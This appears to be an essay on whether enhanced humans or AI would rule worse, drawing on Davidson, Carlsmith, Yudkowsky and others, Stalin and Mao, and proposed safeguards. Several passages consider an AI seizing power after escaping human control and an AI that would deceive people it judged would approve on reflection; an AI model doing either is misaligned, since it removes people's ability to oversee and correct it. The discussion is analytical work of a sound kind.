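In Forethought's rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson compares an AI that seizes power with a person who uses AI to seize it, and leans towards thinking the person would be worse. He argues that developers reward AI models for being kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, and that people are more likely to act out of revenge or sadism. His case for AI's good character rests on how models behaved in early 2025, which is weak evidence about a system that has just escaped human control. He acknowledges that an AI takeover would mean much of the AI's training had failed.

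Davidson's point about selection applies to enhanced people too. Those willing to seize power are probably worse than the group's average, so the person who ends up in charge is not a random member. Screening for altruism would help less than it seems to, because the altruists most likely to take over are those most certain that the world needs them to.

People often behave badly to get or keep power, so Davidson sees some hope that a completely secure ruler would have less reason to. That may be true of an ambitious ruler, but a committed idealist may begin his plan only once he is secure, as Stalin did with collectivisation.

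Enhancement could also remove a common reason for modesty about holding power. Carlsmith points out that people usually have grounds to leave power to someone wiser, such as Lincoln. Someone who can make himself as wise as Lincoln loses that reason. He may conclude that the only remaining question is whose values are best, and most people trust their own values.

### Could anyone correct them?

A more reliable ruler can do more damage if he is harder to correct. Suppose an ordinary ruler is wrong about 30 of every 100 large decisions, and his critics catch 20 of these mistakes in time. The other ten do damage. An enhanced ruler is wrong only 12 times, but his critics can't follow his reasoning or he always wins the argument, so they catch only one. Eleven mistakes now do damage, although he is wrong less than half as often.

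Benson-Tilsen lists several reasons why fewer mistakes might be caught. Society would have no experience of people so far outside the usual range. It might find it harder to notice when they were mistaken, lying or overconfident, and harder to punish them. They might also stop taking advice because they had always been cleverer than everyone around them.

The best reason to think that the future might differ from the past is that enhanced people could correct one another's mistakes. Mao's colleagues depended on him for their safety, whereas enhanced scientists working in different places, with their own jobs and reputations, would not depend on any single leader. But Benson-Tilsen warns that the first large group of enhanced people might form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and criticise one another less.

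A group of advisers is much more likely to miss a fatal flaw in a plan if they share a blind spot. If ten advisers each have a 10 per cent chance of missing the flaw, and their errors are independent, all ten will miss it only once in ten billion cases. If a shared blind spot hides the flaw in 5 per cent of cases, all ten will miss it at least that often, however clever they are. The Bolshevik leaders could consult plenty of clever people, but nearly all of those people shared the same theory of history.

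### Would reflection moderate a fanatic?

Even if the careful procedure existed and someone used it to find out what a fanatic would want on reflection, Althaus and colleagues doubt that the answer would be much kinder than what he wants now. They think a fanatic's deepest wish is often to see his beliefs vindicated, and that he tries to change the facts when they don't fit those beliefs. They cite Yigal Amir, who assassinated Israel's prime minister in 1995, apparently in part because he wanted the Torah's predictions to come true.

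Fred's hatred disappears on reflection because he already thinks hatred is wrong. A fanatic may wish to be more devout and unwavering. Piatakov was proud of giving up his own judgement to the party, so making him more like the person he wished to be might have made him worse.

Althaus and colleagues also imagine the ruler of a theocracy in 2040 who has overseen thousands of executions and now controls a superintelligent AI. To learn the truth, he would have to accept that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his interests might decide to spare him this and reshape the world to fit his faith.

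Yudkowsky's definition requires the procedure to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they want it to, so a believer who rejects all evidence against scripture may have a say in how much he learns. An optimist therefore can't quite dismiss the ruler's reluctance to learn the truth on the grounds that extrapolation seeks what he would want once he knew it. If the designers overrule him, they have already decided that his values are the wrong ones.

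A few historical cases partly test this. Bergström and Duch changed their minds about the Khmer Rouge, while Kaganovich still defended the purges in 1990. None of the three had anything close to full knowledge, so we can't tell whose views an ideal procedure would have left unchanged.

The danger is greatest when the procedure serves one person. If it extrapolated everyone's values, each fanatic would be only one person among billions. Fanatics might still have disproportionate influence, because they tend to have strong, clear preferences. Yudkowsky wrote that such a preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. Althaus and colleagues estimate that perhaps 6 to 12 per cent of people are ideological fanatics, but this estimate is very uncertain and relies mostly on surveys about support for violence.

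Most of the deaths under Stalin and Mao depended on false beliefs, so knowing more would probably have prevented most of them even if neither man's values had improved. Althaus and colleagues predict that desires will eventually matter more than mistakes. That is plausible for a superintelligence and whoever commands it, but much less so for someone with an extra 50 IQ points, who would still be guessing how hundreds of millions of people would respond to his plan. For the first generations of enhanced people, confident error seems a larger danger than bad values.

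### How far can people trust each other's values?

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI reflecting on its goals would drift towards something worthless to humans. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why the same thing would not happen to people. Two moral views can agree about everyday life but conflict when someone pursues them to the limit. A person who wants as much happiness as possible and one who wants as little suffering as possible will both support hospitals. Given unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

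Some people hope that careful reflection would bring everyone's values close enough together. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, also does not assume that people's values lead to a single coherent endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea of one hidden goal for humanity as not very useful.

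Carlsmith thinks many people would run the future far better than an AI with some arbitrary goal. But he notes that nobody has to learn how a neighbour would behave as an all-powerful dictator, because laws and rivals keep the neighbour from becoming one. He therefore thinks the problem is largely how to keep power balanced. A commenter pointed out that population growth constantly fills the world with people whose values differ from ours, and that most of us are better off for it. Different values become much more dangerous when one person can impose them on everyone else.

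Wei Dai, a programmer who has written about AI alignment for many years, is more pessimistic about reflection. In the essay *Morality is Scary* (2021), Dai argues that researchers assume other people, like themselves, suspect they are confused about morality and are eager to think it through. Dai thinks that for most people morality is largely a competition for status, which they gain by displaying the virtues their group admires. The Red Guards fit this description well. If Dai is right, extrapolating people's moral views might only prolong the competition and make the winners more extreme.

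A more hopeful possibility is that such contests depend on fear and the need for the group's approval. Many Red Guards would have suffered if they had been less militant than their classmates, and few people stay that zealous once zeal is no longer rewarded or enforced. An extrapolation that removed the pressure might yield mostly ordinary wishes for safety, family and friends. But enhanced people would not escape the pressure just by being clever, particularly if they all belonged to one admired community.

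### Safeguards and their costs

Four safeguards would answer particular failures in the Soviet Union and China, but each has a cost.

| Safeguard | Failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed power | Nobody could remove Mao after he attacked Peng Dehuai at Lushan | Slow decisions, and new abilities for dangerous people |
| Fixed limits on means | The NKVD shot people to fill quotas | Occasionally forbids an act that would have saved more lives |
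| Reversible steps | China adopted communes almost everywhere within a year | People go on dying of whatever the plan would have cured |
| Protected dissent | Stalin wanted officials imprisoned for an honest view of a grain quota | Opponents can also lie and obstruct |

Benson-Tilsen supports dispersing the technology because a majority can usually restrain the few people who break its rules. A minority could escape that control if it alone had the technology. But dispersed power makes a dangerous project harder to stop, because everyone has to agree to stop. The essayist Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith discusses, fears destructive competition so much that he wants a single "Gardener" to manage the universe for human values, although he admits that central control risks producing another Stalin. The shutdown that Yudkowsky and Soares want would also need an authority strong enough to enforce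 it on every country.

Fixed limits on means have to hold even when the stakes seem enormous. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes such limits for AI. An AI that simply followed humanity's extrapolated wishes would deceive people if it concluded that they would approve on reflection. The paper's rules would put honesty and lawfulness ahead of even those wishes.

The limits also have to cover the right acts. A ban on killing prisoners would have stopped Order 00447, but preventing the Great Leap famine would have required a ban on taking food that people needed to live. Carlsmith suggests drawing on the liberal idea that what people do with their own property is their own business unless it harms others. He imagines a group of law-abiding citizens whose only oddity is a love of making paperclips, and argues that a tolerant society should leave them alone.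 By this standard, a peasant with a private plot was entitled to keep it. But someone has to decide what counts as harm, and Stalin was sure that the peasants were harming others.

Reversible steps would have helped greatly in 1958, when Mao could have tested communes in a few places and waited for an honest count of the harvest before creating more. Benson-Tilsen argues that superintelligent AI allows no such trial because a failed first attempt would kill everyone. Genetic enhancement is also irreversible for the child who receives it. Caution about both would delay any cures that smarter minds might find.

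Among enhanced people, dissent needs more protection than the right to speak. Critics can't find the flaw in an argument they can't follow, so some of them would have to be enhanced too, with their own access to the evidence and employers whom the leader could not influence. They would be expensive, and they would delay good plans as well as bad ones. They would also have to see the most dangerous research to judge it, so more people could steal it.
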